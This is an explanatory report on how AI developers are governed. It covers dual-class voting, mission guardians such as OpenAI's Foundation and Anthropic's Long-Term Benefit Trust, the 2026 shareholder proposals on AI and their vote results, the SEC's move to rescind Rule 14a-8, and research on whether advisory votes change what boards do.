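# Minority safety proposals and advisory voices in the governance of AI developers

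## Who holds power at an AI developer, and what kinds of voice can a minority have?

Corporate governance is the set of laws, contracts and customs that determines who decides what a company does and who can hold those people accountable. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, this includes who decides how much testing a new model gets before release and who, if anyone, could stop the release.

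People who want an AI developer to be more careful are usually a minority among those with a say. Some own a small part of the company, while others work there, advise it from outside, or have legal authority to protect its stated mission. What each can do depends first on ordinary company law, and then on how founders and investors have changed the default rules at particular companies.

### How a company is run

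Shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive hires the managers, who decide from day to day what the company builds, tests and sells. When Anthropic announced its own unusual structure in 2023, it described three reasons directors normally answer to shareholders: shareholders elect and remove them, shareholders can sue them, and the company often pays them in shares. Nobody else has these rights. A member of the public harmed by a product may sue the company but cannot vote out a director.

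Shareholders cannot directly order a company to do something. Someone with 1% of Microsoft cannot instruct it to postpone a model, and even someone with 60% would have to elect directors willing to do it. Most shareholder resolutions about AI are therefore advisory, or "precatory", which means the board does not have to follow them even if they pass.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the interests of the company and its shareholders above their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge does not review whether a decision was wise if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves and acted in good faith. So a shareholder who thinks a board released a model recklessly will rarely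 get a court to reconsider the decision. The rule also protects a board that holds a model back and loses money, as long as the board can connect the delay to the company's long-term interest.

The law therefore leaves directors of an ordinary company considerable room for caution, but they mostly lack a reason to use it. Anthropic concluded that all the key mechanisms of accountability push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. The former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine went further in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), arguing that pension funds, asset managers and other large investors press managers to deliver immediate returns or lose their jobs, and that this pressure reaches the companies developing AI. Strine's account fits companies with widely spread shares, such as Microsoft and Amazon, but it fits less well where founders hold most of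 the votes, because outside investors there cannot replace anyone.

### Shares, votes and founders

Anyone can buy shares in a listed company on a stock exchange, and the company must publish its accounts, risks and voting arrangements. A private company chooses its investors and sets their rights in contracts that are often not public. OpenAI is private. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, listed later that year, and Anthropic filed a prospectus in the autumn to offer shares to the public.

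In the simplest arrangement, every share carries one vote. Microsoft and Amazon work this way, and no single holder comes near a majority at either. Many technology founders have instead kept control through dual-class shares, in which some shares, usually the founders', carry many votes each. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one, the founder has 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes. This is a majority once *f* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%, and it reaches 62% when *f* is 14%. The figures at Meta are nearly the same. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, the proponents of a resolution put Mark Zuckerberg's economic interest at 14% and his share of the votes at more than 61%.

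Alphabet, Google's parent, has three types of share, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held 52.7% of the voting power at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. The non-voting shares help preserve that majority, because Alphabet can use them to pay staff and buy companies without diluting the founders' votes.

Alphabet's other shareholders have formal rights that help them only if they can assemble a majority. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists yearly election of every director, a majority voting standard, and removal with or without cause. The company's charter rules out cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. Without it, a bloc with 52.7% of the vote fills all ten seats on the board. With cumulative voting, a bloc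 can secure *k* of *n* seats once its share of the vote passes *k*/(*n* + 1), so the remaining 47.3%, voting together, could fill five of the ten.

The founders can also use their extra votes to block proposals to remove those votes. In 2026, most of the other shareholders at both Alphabet and Meta backed a change to one vote per share, but the change failed, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

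SpaceX went further. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, gives Musk's class of shares ten votes each and, separately, the right to elect a majority of the board. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected that this second right would last as long as a single share of that class existed. Musk's majority of the total vote lets him fill the remaining seats too. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the same class can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so he would have to vote for his own dismissal.

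Meta's board, in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), defended founder control as a way for directors and managers to concentrate on the long term, and a founder who cared about safety could use it to resist impatient investors. But it makes everything depend on the founder's judgment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. We can't know whether Meta would have acted sooner with equal votes, but those shareholders would have had a way to force a decision.

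### Companies with a mission

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. PBC status widens what directors may consider but does not change who can dismiss them. Anthropic itself has said that this status permits a board to weigh the public interest but does not make the board accountable to the public.

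Both companies also have a mission guardian, meaning a person or body not chosen by investors that has the power to put the company's mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot pay its surplus to owners, and its directors answer for its charitable purpose mainly to state attorneys general. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company after the reorganisation of October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. It controls the company through special rights to appoint every director and replace them at any time.

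Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the reorganisation, added that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but others can also dismiss them. The two bodies would also not be fully separate under the plan OpenAI announced, because all but one of the Foundation's directors would sit on the company's board. A second Foundation director was due to leave that board within a year.

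Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to a Reuters report on Anthropic's listing documents, carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals generally.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who holds the deciding votes |
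|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Shareholders, every year | Larry Page and Sergey Brin (about 53%) |
| Meta | Shareholders, every year | Mark Zuckerberg (about 61%) |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, every year | No single holder |
| Amazon | Shareholders, every year | No single holder |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The LTBT elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest | The trustees for the majority; the seven co-founders for the rest (50.1%) |
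| SpaceX | Holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority; all shareholders elect the rest | Elon Musk, for both |

Outside shareholders (those other than the founders or insiders who hold the extra votes) can choose a board at only two of these seven companies. Anthropic and SpaceX are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts them from some requirements for independent oversight. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

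### A scale of rights

Giving safety advocates "a voice" can mean very different things. Five rights are worth distinguishing, in rough order from weakest to strongest.

1. To be heard: the holder can put a view in front of those who decide. Shareholders at Meta's 2026 meeting could vote on a request for a report on how the company oversees the data its AI uses, because a federal rule, Rule 14a-8, makes listed companies print qualifying proposals in their own voting materials.
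2. To be informed: the holder learns of a decision in time to react. Anthropic's trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company.
3. To delay: the holder can postpone an action. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can hold a model back while it has safety concerns.
4. To approve or veto: the action may not go ahead without the holder's consent. The OpenAI Foundation has such an approval right over safety and security decisions, which in Not For Private Gain's account includes the power to halt a release outright.
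5. To appoint and remove: the holder chooses, and usually can dismiss, some or all directors. Anthropic's trust has this right over a majority of the board.

A stronger right does not always include the weaker ones. The power to appoint directors has the widest reach, but it is slow and indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained that Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can only replace directors, who could then dismiss him. A veto takes effect on the day of the decision, but its holder can only block actions, not make a company hire more safety researchers or run a longer test.

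All the stronger rights depend on information, because a guardian who does not know that a release is coming cannot block it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the trust's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a broad power for trustees to request information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

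### What each minority can withhold

Rights on paper are one source of influence. Another is the ability to refuse something the company needs.

Shareholders can withhold votes and capital. Their votes count for little if a founder holds a majority, and a company with plenty of money has little need of their capital. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents by the blogger thezvi, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in mid-2026. No single investor could have put pressure on it by refusing to buy more shares. That may change, since Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Investors also don't always get votes in return for their capital. Google and Amazon hold their Anthropic stakes in shares without ordinary voting rights.

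An outside adviser lends a company credibility and can withdraw it by resigning publicly. The resignation hurts the company only if it still wants that credibility.

Mission guardians can withhold consent where the company's founding documents require it. Their weak point is the removal threshold, the share of votes investors need to dismiss a guardian or end its powers. Critics call a clause that gives investors this power a "kill switch". Anthropic included one from the start, which lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement.

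Employees can withhold labour, and fifty who leave together are harder to replace than one. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, so losing even a small team with rare skills could be expensive.

The groups overlap. Many employees own shares, and Anthropic describes its trust as advising the board and leadership as well as choosing directors.

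The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of the choice these people face. A member of an organisation that is getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most go first and those who remain complain less. Loyalty, for Hirschman, is the attachment that keeps members inside long enough to try to change things. For a cautious shareholder, exit means selling to someone who may be less cautious, while the company goes on building the same models. Anthropic's founding group quit OpenAI in 2020, giving up their voice there, and started a competitor where they held the kind of control that dissenters inside a company seldom get.

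## What happens to shareholder proposals about AI?

A shareholder who is unhappy with a company can propose a resolution at its annual meeting instead of selling their shares. In 1942 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the US stock markets, adopted the first version of Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying resolutions in their own voting materials. By then most shareholders voted by proxy, returning a card that authorised someone else to vote on their behalf, so a resolution missing from the card had little chance of passing. *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how the SEC also came to read state law as barring most resolutions that order a company to act, which is why nearly all proposals are only advisory.

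Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rejected all ten proposals about AI that they voted on in 2026. Seven got less than a tenth of the vote.

### From filing to vote

One of the ten came before Amazon's meeting in May. Brian Kariger, an individual shareholder, and Mercy Investment Services, which manages money for a Catholic order, asked the company to explain how it would keep its climate commitments while building data centres for AI. Amazon has promised net-zero emissions by 2040. The filers pointed out that utilities in Virginia, where Amazon has data centres, were planning new gas plants to meet the demand.

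Filing a shareholder proposal takes little money. A shareholder qualifies by holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, and may submit one proposal of up to 500 words.

The company can then try to keep the proposal off the ballot on any of thirteen grounds. Amazon did not contest the data-centre proposal, but its proxy statement, the document that accompanies the ballot, lists seven others that it excluded (Amazon, 2026). Amazon argued that two repeated earlier proposals that had won too little support, that it had already implemented another, and that most of the rest would interfere in its ordinary business or micromanage it. The ordinary-business ground could be used against proposals for longer safety tests or later releases, because boards usually treat product timing as management's job.

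Filers also negotiate with companies, and may withdraw a proposal if the company promises a report or a policy change. Filers withdrew two proposals at Amazon in 2026. Withdrawn proposals don't appear in the voting results, so those results understate what filers gain.

If a proposal survives, the board prints its reply beside it. Amazon's board recommended a vote against the data-centre proposal, arguing that the company already published the information. It reported that carbon intensity, the emissions for each unit of business, had fallen by 4% in 2024 while the business grew by 11%. Together, these figures imply that total emissions, which were the filers' concern, rose by 6% or 7%.

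The voting procedure also slightly favours the board. Amazon counts a proxy card returned without instructions as a vote for the board's recommendation. The proposal received 18.4% of the votes, down from 20.1% a year earlier.

The result also determines whether the filers can submit the proposal again. A company may exclude a proposal for about three years if it got less than 5% in its only recent vote, less than 15% after two votes, or less than 25% after three or more. The data-centre proposal met the 15% threshold in its second vote, but a third vote at the same level would fall below 25% and let Amazon exclude it.

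### How AI proposals fared in 2026

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The 2026 figure exaggerates the decline. It matches the simple mean of ten results, including one that was almost zero for procedural reasons. Without that result, the mean is 8.5%. Support for the proposals that were resubmitted in 2026 barely changed. Support for one on AI training data rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and fell from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Most of the decline since 2025 therefore comes from a different mix of proposals. The much larger drop from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain.

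The last column of the table below estimates support among shareholders other than the founders. The Alphabet results come from Glass Lewis and from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), the data company sec-api's analysis of the official count.

| Subject of the proposal | Company | Support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of data used in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 31% |
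| Oversight of data used in AI | Meta | 10.2% | 33% |
| AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 24% |
| Data protection in AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21% |
| Data centres and climate commitments | Amazon | 18.4% | no founder majority |
| Data centres and climate commitments | Alphabet | 7.4% | 19% |
| Data centres and climate commitments | Meta | 6.9% | 22% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 10% |
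| Water use in AI development | Alphabet | 1.5% | 4% |
| Worker council on AI | Amazon | 0.0006% | no founder majority |

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the data proposal. The group asked each company to assess the risks, including those to public welfare, of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop and train AI. At Meta, a different item on the same ballot, a request for yearly votes on executive pay, received about 27% support, according to the official count in the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Some accounts mistakenly attribute that figure to the data proposal.

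At Alphabet, a Canadian church pension plan wanted the board to write AI oversight into the charter of its audit committee. The proposal addressed who on a board is responsible for AI risk more directly than most do, but it did badly even among outside shareholders. The board replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once before the end of the year. The sec-api analysis credits the proposal with moving the company before the vote, but the timing alone doesn't show that Alphabet set up the committee because of it. Glass Lewis suggested another reason for the low vote, that investors may think audit committees already have too much to do.

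The strangest result was for a proposed worker council at Amazon. United for Respect (2026), which campaigns for retail workers, wanted a council of mainly hourly warehouse and frontline staff to review the company's use of AI and robots, including in hiring, scheduling, discipline and dismissal. Glass Lewis reported 0.001% support and cited it, together with Alphabet's 3.7%, as a sign that investors hesitate to override a board unless they see a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the official count as 49,093 votes for and 7,888,309,366 against, or 0.0006% support.

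Hardly any of those 7.9 billion votes reflect a decision about the council, so the result is not evidence of what investors think of worker councils. A representative presented the proposal from the floor of the meeting, under Amazon's bylaws instead of Rule 14a-8, so the proxy card had no box for it. Amazon had announced beforehand that the people holding shareholders' proxies would use their discretion to vote against it. The total number of votes, including abstentions, is exactly the same as the total on the data-centre proposal. Since 1.44 billion shares backed that proposal and almost none backed the council, Amazon's representatives must have cast the votes of many climate-minded shareholders against the council, though those shareholders had not been asked about it.

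None of the 25 shareholder proposals on the three companies' 2026 ballots was about catastrophic risk, such as losing control of an AI system or helping someone build a biological weapon. The filers were mostly religious investors, pension funds, labour groups and conservative campaigners, and they raised concerns they already had about climate, privacy, jobs and political bias. So the results don't show how investors would vote on a request to delay a dangerous model. OpenAI, where that question would be more pressing, is private and not covered by the rule.

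Microsoft's latest completed shareholder meeting, on 5 December 2025, had the same gap. According to Microsoft (2025), the data proposal got 13.4% of the vote, one on AI tools for oil and gas production got 8.8%, and one on censorship in generative AI got 0.7%. Two human rights proposals did far better. A request for a report on data operations in places with serious abuses got 27.5%, and one on how the company checks for human rights harm got 26.3%. GeekWire linked the interest in these proposals to a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. Nobody holds a controlling block at Microsoft, so these percentages need no correction for one.

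Both subjects are back on the ballot for 8 December 2026, along with climate disclosure and splitting the roles of chair and chief executive, according to the German investor site aktiencheck.de in *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). Investor Advocates for Social Justice explained in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the request on human rights checks is now about whether customers such as armies misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services. An order of Catholic sisters and 55 other shareholders filed the request. Together they hold more than $300 million of stock, almost four times what the filers held a year earlier but still a tiny fraction of the company.

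### Subtracting the founders' votes

At Meta and Alphabet the reported percentages say little about outside opinion, since the founders hold most of the votes. A simple correction is possible. Let *s* be the reported support, *f* the founders' share of all votes and *t* the turnout, and assume that the founders vote against. The votes in favour then come entirely from outside shareholders and amount to *st* of all possible votes. Outside shareholders cast *t* − *f* in total. Their support is therefore

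*st* / (*t* − *f*) = *s* / (1 − *f*/*t*).

For Meta's data proposal, *s* is 10.2%, *f* is 60.8% and *t* is about 92%, which gives outside support of 30%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because Meta's turnout includes shares that brokers hold for clients who sent no instructions, and brokers are not allowed to vote those shares on shareholder proposals. Without them, *t* is about 88% and outside support is 33%. *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov, gets the same answer by subtracting Mark Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes. On either figure, the proposal would have failed without Zuckerberg's votes.

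The proposals for one vote per share had very different results. Meta's proposal received 26.5% of the total vote and 85% of the vote among outside shareholders, while Alphabet's received 31.2% and about 79%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives the outside figure for Alphabet as 96%, but it counts every ten-vote share as a vote against. Page and Brin don't own all of those shares, and some of the other holders may have voted in favour or not voted. It would therefore be wrong to blame founder control for the failure of the AI proposals as well.

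Founder votes do make it harder to refile AI proposals, because they count towards the support thresholds for filing again. At Meta, a proposal needs about 48% of the outside vote to reach 15% of the whole vote, and about 81% to reach 25%. The data proposal has had two votes at each of Meta and Alphabet and fell short of 15% every time, so both companies may leave it off their 2027 ballots even though nearly a third of outside shareholders backed it. At Amazon or Microsoft, shareholders could refile a proposal indefinitely with that level of support. The co-founders' majority at Anthropic could also make refiling harder.

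### Why support is low

Glass Lewis thinks investors judge these proposals on their merits and find many of them weak. It believes shareholders give boards wide discretion over how to organise oversight as long as the company seems to be managing the main risks. Amazon's board has complained more bluntly about proposals that repeat last year's, contain errors, or serve mainly to win publicity or raise funds for the filer.

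Another explanation is that a few large fund managers, who vote on behalf of millions of savers, now side with boards on most social and environmental questions, regardless of a proposal's content. Reuters noted in *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) that major fund firms have given less and less support to many resolutions on subjects like climate and workforce diversity. Such proposals also face political pressure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how funds should vote, and told the SEC to review its rules on shareholder proposals.

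Outside shareholders don't defer to boards on everything. At Alphabet, 4% of their votes supported the water proposal, 31% the data proposal and 79% equal voting, though the board opposed all three. They also seem to distinguish between companies. The data proposal won about a third of the outside vote at Meta and Alphabet but only 13.4% at Microsoft and, according to PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, 10.8% at Amazon. Perhaps investors trust the boards of Microsoft and Amazon more with data, or resent having no power at Meta and Alphabet.

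Still, the vote totals would look much the same if fund managers supported shareholder rights everywhere and deferred to boards on everything else. US funds have to disclose how they voted, so comparing votes by manager could test this. The difference matters to anyone planning a safety proposal, because better drafting might persuade a sceptical investor but wouldn't change the vote of a fund with a policy of deference.

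### The loss of the channel

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked the SEC's staff first. The company had to justify the exclusion, the filer could respond, and the staff said in a few sentences whether they saw some basis for excluding the proposal. Only a court could settle the matter, but most companies included the proposal if the staff disagreed with them.

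In November 2025 the SEC staff stopped giving opinions for the coming proxy season on whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals, except on one question of state law. They cited the backlog from a government shutdown. A company still had to give notice that it planned to exclude a proposal. If it also wanted a letter from the SEC, it could state that it had a proper basis for the exclusion, and the staff would reply that they did not object, without checking the basis.

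In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff agreed on five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote. Amazon maintains that it applied the same standards as before, and the staff might have agreed with it on some or all of the seven. Most had nothing to do with AI, though one dealt with how Amazon vets customers who use certain products and another with its human rights standards. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists as omitted a proposal asking Amazon to report on whether its AI sales follow its own responsible-AI policy. This may be one of the seven under another description.

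SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged Amazon shareholders to vote out the directors responsible, four current or former members of the committee that handles governance, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). Shareholders re-elected all four, with between 6% and 10% voting against.

Amazon was not typical. Meta excluded no proposals in 2026, and Alphabet gave notice that it intended to exclude one. Ising, Mueller and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, report in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that companies as a whole excluded fewer proposals than before, while more filers sued. Writing for investors in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues counted six lawsuits. They agree that fear of litigation led many companies to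 print proposals they might have excluded, but argue that companies singled out small shareholders who could not afford to sue. They add that AI proposals fared especially badly because SEC staff had never issued guidance on them. They expect companies to exclude far more proposals once the absence of a referee becomes permanent.

In August 2026 SEC staff announced that they would answer no more requests of any kind under Rule 14a-8. On 16 September the SEC proposed in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) to abolish the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own documents.

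The SEC's main argument is now that Congress never authorised it to intrude on state company law in this way, according to the National Law Review (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule in 1947, so a final repeal on this ground would reject a reading that has stood for almost eighty years. The policy argument is that a small number of campaigners make all shareholders pay for debates that have little to do with the company's value. Ising and colleagues note that ten filers accounted for a substantial majority of the more than 802 proposals submitted in the 2025 season. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has also questioned why shareholders should be able to make companies canvass for their proposals at little or no cost to themselves.

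Lewis and colleagues defend the low cost because it gives small investors access on the same terms at every listed company. They credit proposals with spreading yearly director elections and majority voting, and they think managers with short-term incentives tend to hide long-term risks unless someone outside raises them. They predict that without the rule, shareholders would file more lawsuits and vote more often against directors and executive pay. The company lawyers accept that proposals led to a handful of important governance reforms. The two sides disagree mainly about social and environmental proposals, and almost all AI proposals so far fall into that group or close to it.

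State law would give small investors a poor substitute for the federal rule. Delaware, where Amazon and Meta are incorporated, has never settled whether shareholders have a right to vote on advisory proposals. Since 2025, Texas has allowed companies to require that anyone filing a proposal hold $1 million or 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit holders of 67% of the votes. The $1 million threshold is often the lower of the two, and it is 500 times the smallest stake that qualifies under the federal rule.

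Investors could still raise proposals from the floor, as United for Respect did at Amazon. At present, a filer can stop the company from using its discretion to vote shareholders' proxies against such a proposal by sending its own voting materials to holders of enough shares to pass it. Two labour organisations did this at Warrior Met Coal in 2024 and forced the company to put five proposals on its proxy card. The SEC also wants to change this rule, so that companies could vote shareholders' proxies against any floor proposal they had described in advance, unless a shareholder ticked a box to refuse. Many people won't tick it, and results like the 0.0006% at Amazon could become common.

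The public had until 20 November 2026 to comment, and the rule stays in force unless the SEC adopts a final repeal. A few investors are trying to secure the same rights by contract. In September, Microsoft agreed to keep the current thresholds for a year at the request of Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the group behind the AI data proposal. Reuters reported that the group had similar requests pending at Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Procter & Gamble's board opposed the idea as premature. Amazon shareholders who want a proposal on the 2027 ballot must file it by 10 December 2026, before they can know whether the rule will still exist when the company prints the ballot.

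## Do advisory shareholder votes change what companies do?

Some boards ignore advisory proposals for years after they pass. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, a majority voted six years in a row to ask for yearly elections of every director, and the board ignored each vote. Other boards have complied within months of losing a vote.

Most research on when advisory votes change what companies do concerns proposals about governance, such as how shareholders elect directors or a company's takeover defences. Proposals about a company's effect on society have won majorities much less often, and none of the AI proposals of 2026 came close to a majority.

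### What boards do after losing a vote

In *Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders*, Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010) followed 620 advisory governance proposals that won a majority of the votes cast between 1997 and 2004 at companies in the S&P 1500, which make up most of the US stock market by value. Almost all the boards had opposed the proposals before the vote, so carrying them out meant reversing their position.

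Boards took a significant step towards carrying out 193 of the proposals, or 31.1%, within a year. When boards rejected a proposal, shareholders often resubmitted it, and boards eventually adopted about half of the proposals if we count each one once per company. Boards also became more responsive. They carried out 5 of the 31 proposals that won a majority in 1997, and 66 of 156 in 2003, after the accounting fraud at Enron and similar scandals. By then, a board that ignored a majority vote risked bad press and a campaign against its directors.

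Boards were more likely to act on proposals that won larger majorities. They acted on 23.9% of those with 50% to 60% support and on more than 39% of those with 70% to 90%. They were also more likely to act if a union or an institution had filed the proposal, or if another company in the industry had recently made the same change. The proportion of independent directors made no detectable difference.

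Companies almost never carried out proposals that fell short of a majority. Ertimur and colleagues checked 126 proposals that asked for something easy to verify, such as removing a takeover defence, and had received between 30% and 50% of the vote. Companies had carried out four, all with more than 40% support.

Outside directors, who don't work for the company, had a personal reason to respond to these votes. In the sample, 14.8% of them had left the board by the next annual meeting. If the board carried out a proposal that had won a majority vote, a director's chance of leaving was 2.8 percentage points lower, a drop of about a fifth. It was 4.9 points lower if support had averaged more than 70%. Directors on boards that carried out these proposals were also 5.2 points less likely to lose seats at other companies, from a base of 26.9%. The results held after Ertimur and colleagues allowed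 for accounting restatements, shareholder lawsuits and contested elections. Still, a board that responds to votes may also treat shareholders better in ways the data don't capture, so we can't be sure that directors lost seats because they ignored a vote.

Founder control removes only part of this pressure, because it doesn't protect a director's seats at other companies.

### Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats

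These counts don't show whether the changes did any good. Shareholders tend to support governance proposals at companies that are already doing badly, so a simple comparison of companies couldn't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the problems that led to it.

Economists try to avoid this problem with a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose similar proposals get 50.5% of the vote at one company and 49.5% at another. Small accidents, such as whether one fund remembered to vote, may have decided which of them passed. Across many close votes, the companies just above the line should therefore resemble those just below it in everything except the result, so researchers can attribute later differences to the result. Investors also can't predict a close vote, so the share price won't have adjusted in advance.

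Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012), in *The Vote is Cast*, used this method on governance proposals at S&P 1500 companies. A narrow win raised the share price by 1.3% on the day of the vote, after adjusting for market movements. Winning an advisory vote makes adoption more likely but not certain, so adoption itself must be worth more than 1.3%. They estimated its value at 2.8% of the company. If the uncertainty about adoption explains the whole difference between the two figures, investors thought a narrow win raised the chance of adoption by about 46 percentage points.

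Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe also studied shareholder proposals for a regular vote on executive pay. Companies that adopted such votes gained about 4% in market value and became more profitable, but the level and structure of pay changed little. The economists think the votes worked as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive. Managers may therefore respond to a vote without making the proposed change, such as adopting a particular safety test.

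*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) applied the method to social responsibility proposals from 1997 to 2012. Share prices rose when such proposals narrowly passed, and the companies' financial results later improved. Further work with the same method also found a rise in share prices but no lasting financial improvement, possibly because some companies complied only in form. All these results measure benefits to shareholders, not to workers or the environment.

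*Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2016) came closer to measuring conduct. It compared the competitors of companies where a shareholder proposal narrowly passed with the competitors of companies where one narrowly failed. The first group had higher social responsibility scores the following year.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of a proposal with 10% support. The method measures the effect of crossing the 50% line at companies that were close to it. Nothing changes abruptly at 10%, and a company where a proposal gets 10% may differ in many ways from one where it gets 5%. Researchers could make a similar comparison at the thresholds for refiling, but it would only show the effect of being allowed another vote. Social proposals that come close to a majority are also unusual in having so much support.

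Even close votes may be less random than the method requires. In *Management (of) Proposals*, Babenko, Choi and Sen (2018) studied proposals made by management between 2003 and 2015 and found that significantly more passed narrowly than failed narrowly. They take this as evidence that managers manipulate the vote. If managers can also influence close votes on shareholder proposals, the companies where those proposals narrowly fail may be the ones with the most determined managers.

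Boards can also harm a company by following shareholder votes. According to Gantchev and Giannetti, proposals from the most active individual filers reduce a company's value if they pass, and directors may carry them out to protect their careers. But shareholder proposals add value on average at companies whose shareholders are better informed.

### Why a manager may learn nothing from a vote

An advisory vote is supposed to tell managers what shareholders think. *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (Levit and Malenko, 2010) presents a mathematical model of when it does.

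In the model, each shareholder has some private information about whether a proposal would be good for the company. They all vote, and the manager decides what to do after seeing the total. The manager may have personal reasons to dislike the proposal and so may want stronger evidence than the shareholders would.

A shareholder's vote matters only if it changes the manager's decision. A rational shareholder therefore considers what must be true in that case, rather than simply voting according to what they know. A small example shows how this can go wrong.

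Suppose five shareholders vote on whether a company should test its AI models for longer before release. Before any research, the policy is equally likely to be good or bad for the company. Each shareholder gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so they want it whenever the chance that it is good exceeds 50%. Each shareholder has done research that gives the right answer two times out of three, so each favourable finding doubles the odds that the policy is good and each unfavourable one halves them.

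| Favourable findings out of five | Chance that the policy is good |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 97% |

If the manager wants the same thing as the shareholders, three honest votes in favour are enough for the manager to adopt the policy. A shareholder with an unfavourable finding can then change the decision only if the other four split two against two. In that case, two findings are favourable and three are unfavourable, so the policy has a 33% chance of being good and the shareholder votes against it. Everyone votes honestly, and the manager learns from the result.

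Now suppose the manager dislikes the policy and would adopt it only if the chance that it is good were at least 85%. If shareholders vote honestly, that takes four votes in favour. A shareholder with an unfavourable finding can now change the decision only if exactly three of the other four vote in favour. In that case, three findings would be favourable and two unfavourable, so the chance that the policy is good would be 67%. This shareholder would want the policy at those odds, so they vote for it despite their own research. The others reason the same way, and all five vote in favour whatever they found. The manager learns nothing from the unanimous vote, still thinks the chance is 50%, and rejects the policy.

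If the vote were binding and three votes decided the matter, the manager's higher standard would be irrelevant and shareholders could vote honestly again. Levit and Malenko show that binding votes always convey some information, though advisory votes sometimes convey more.

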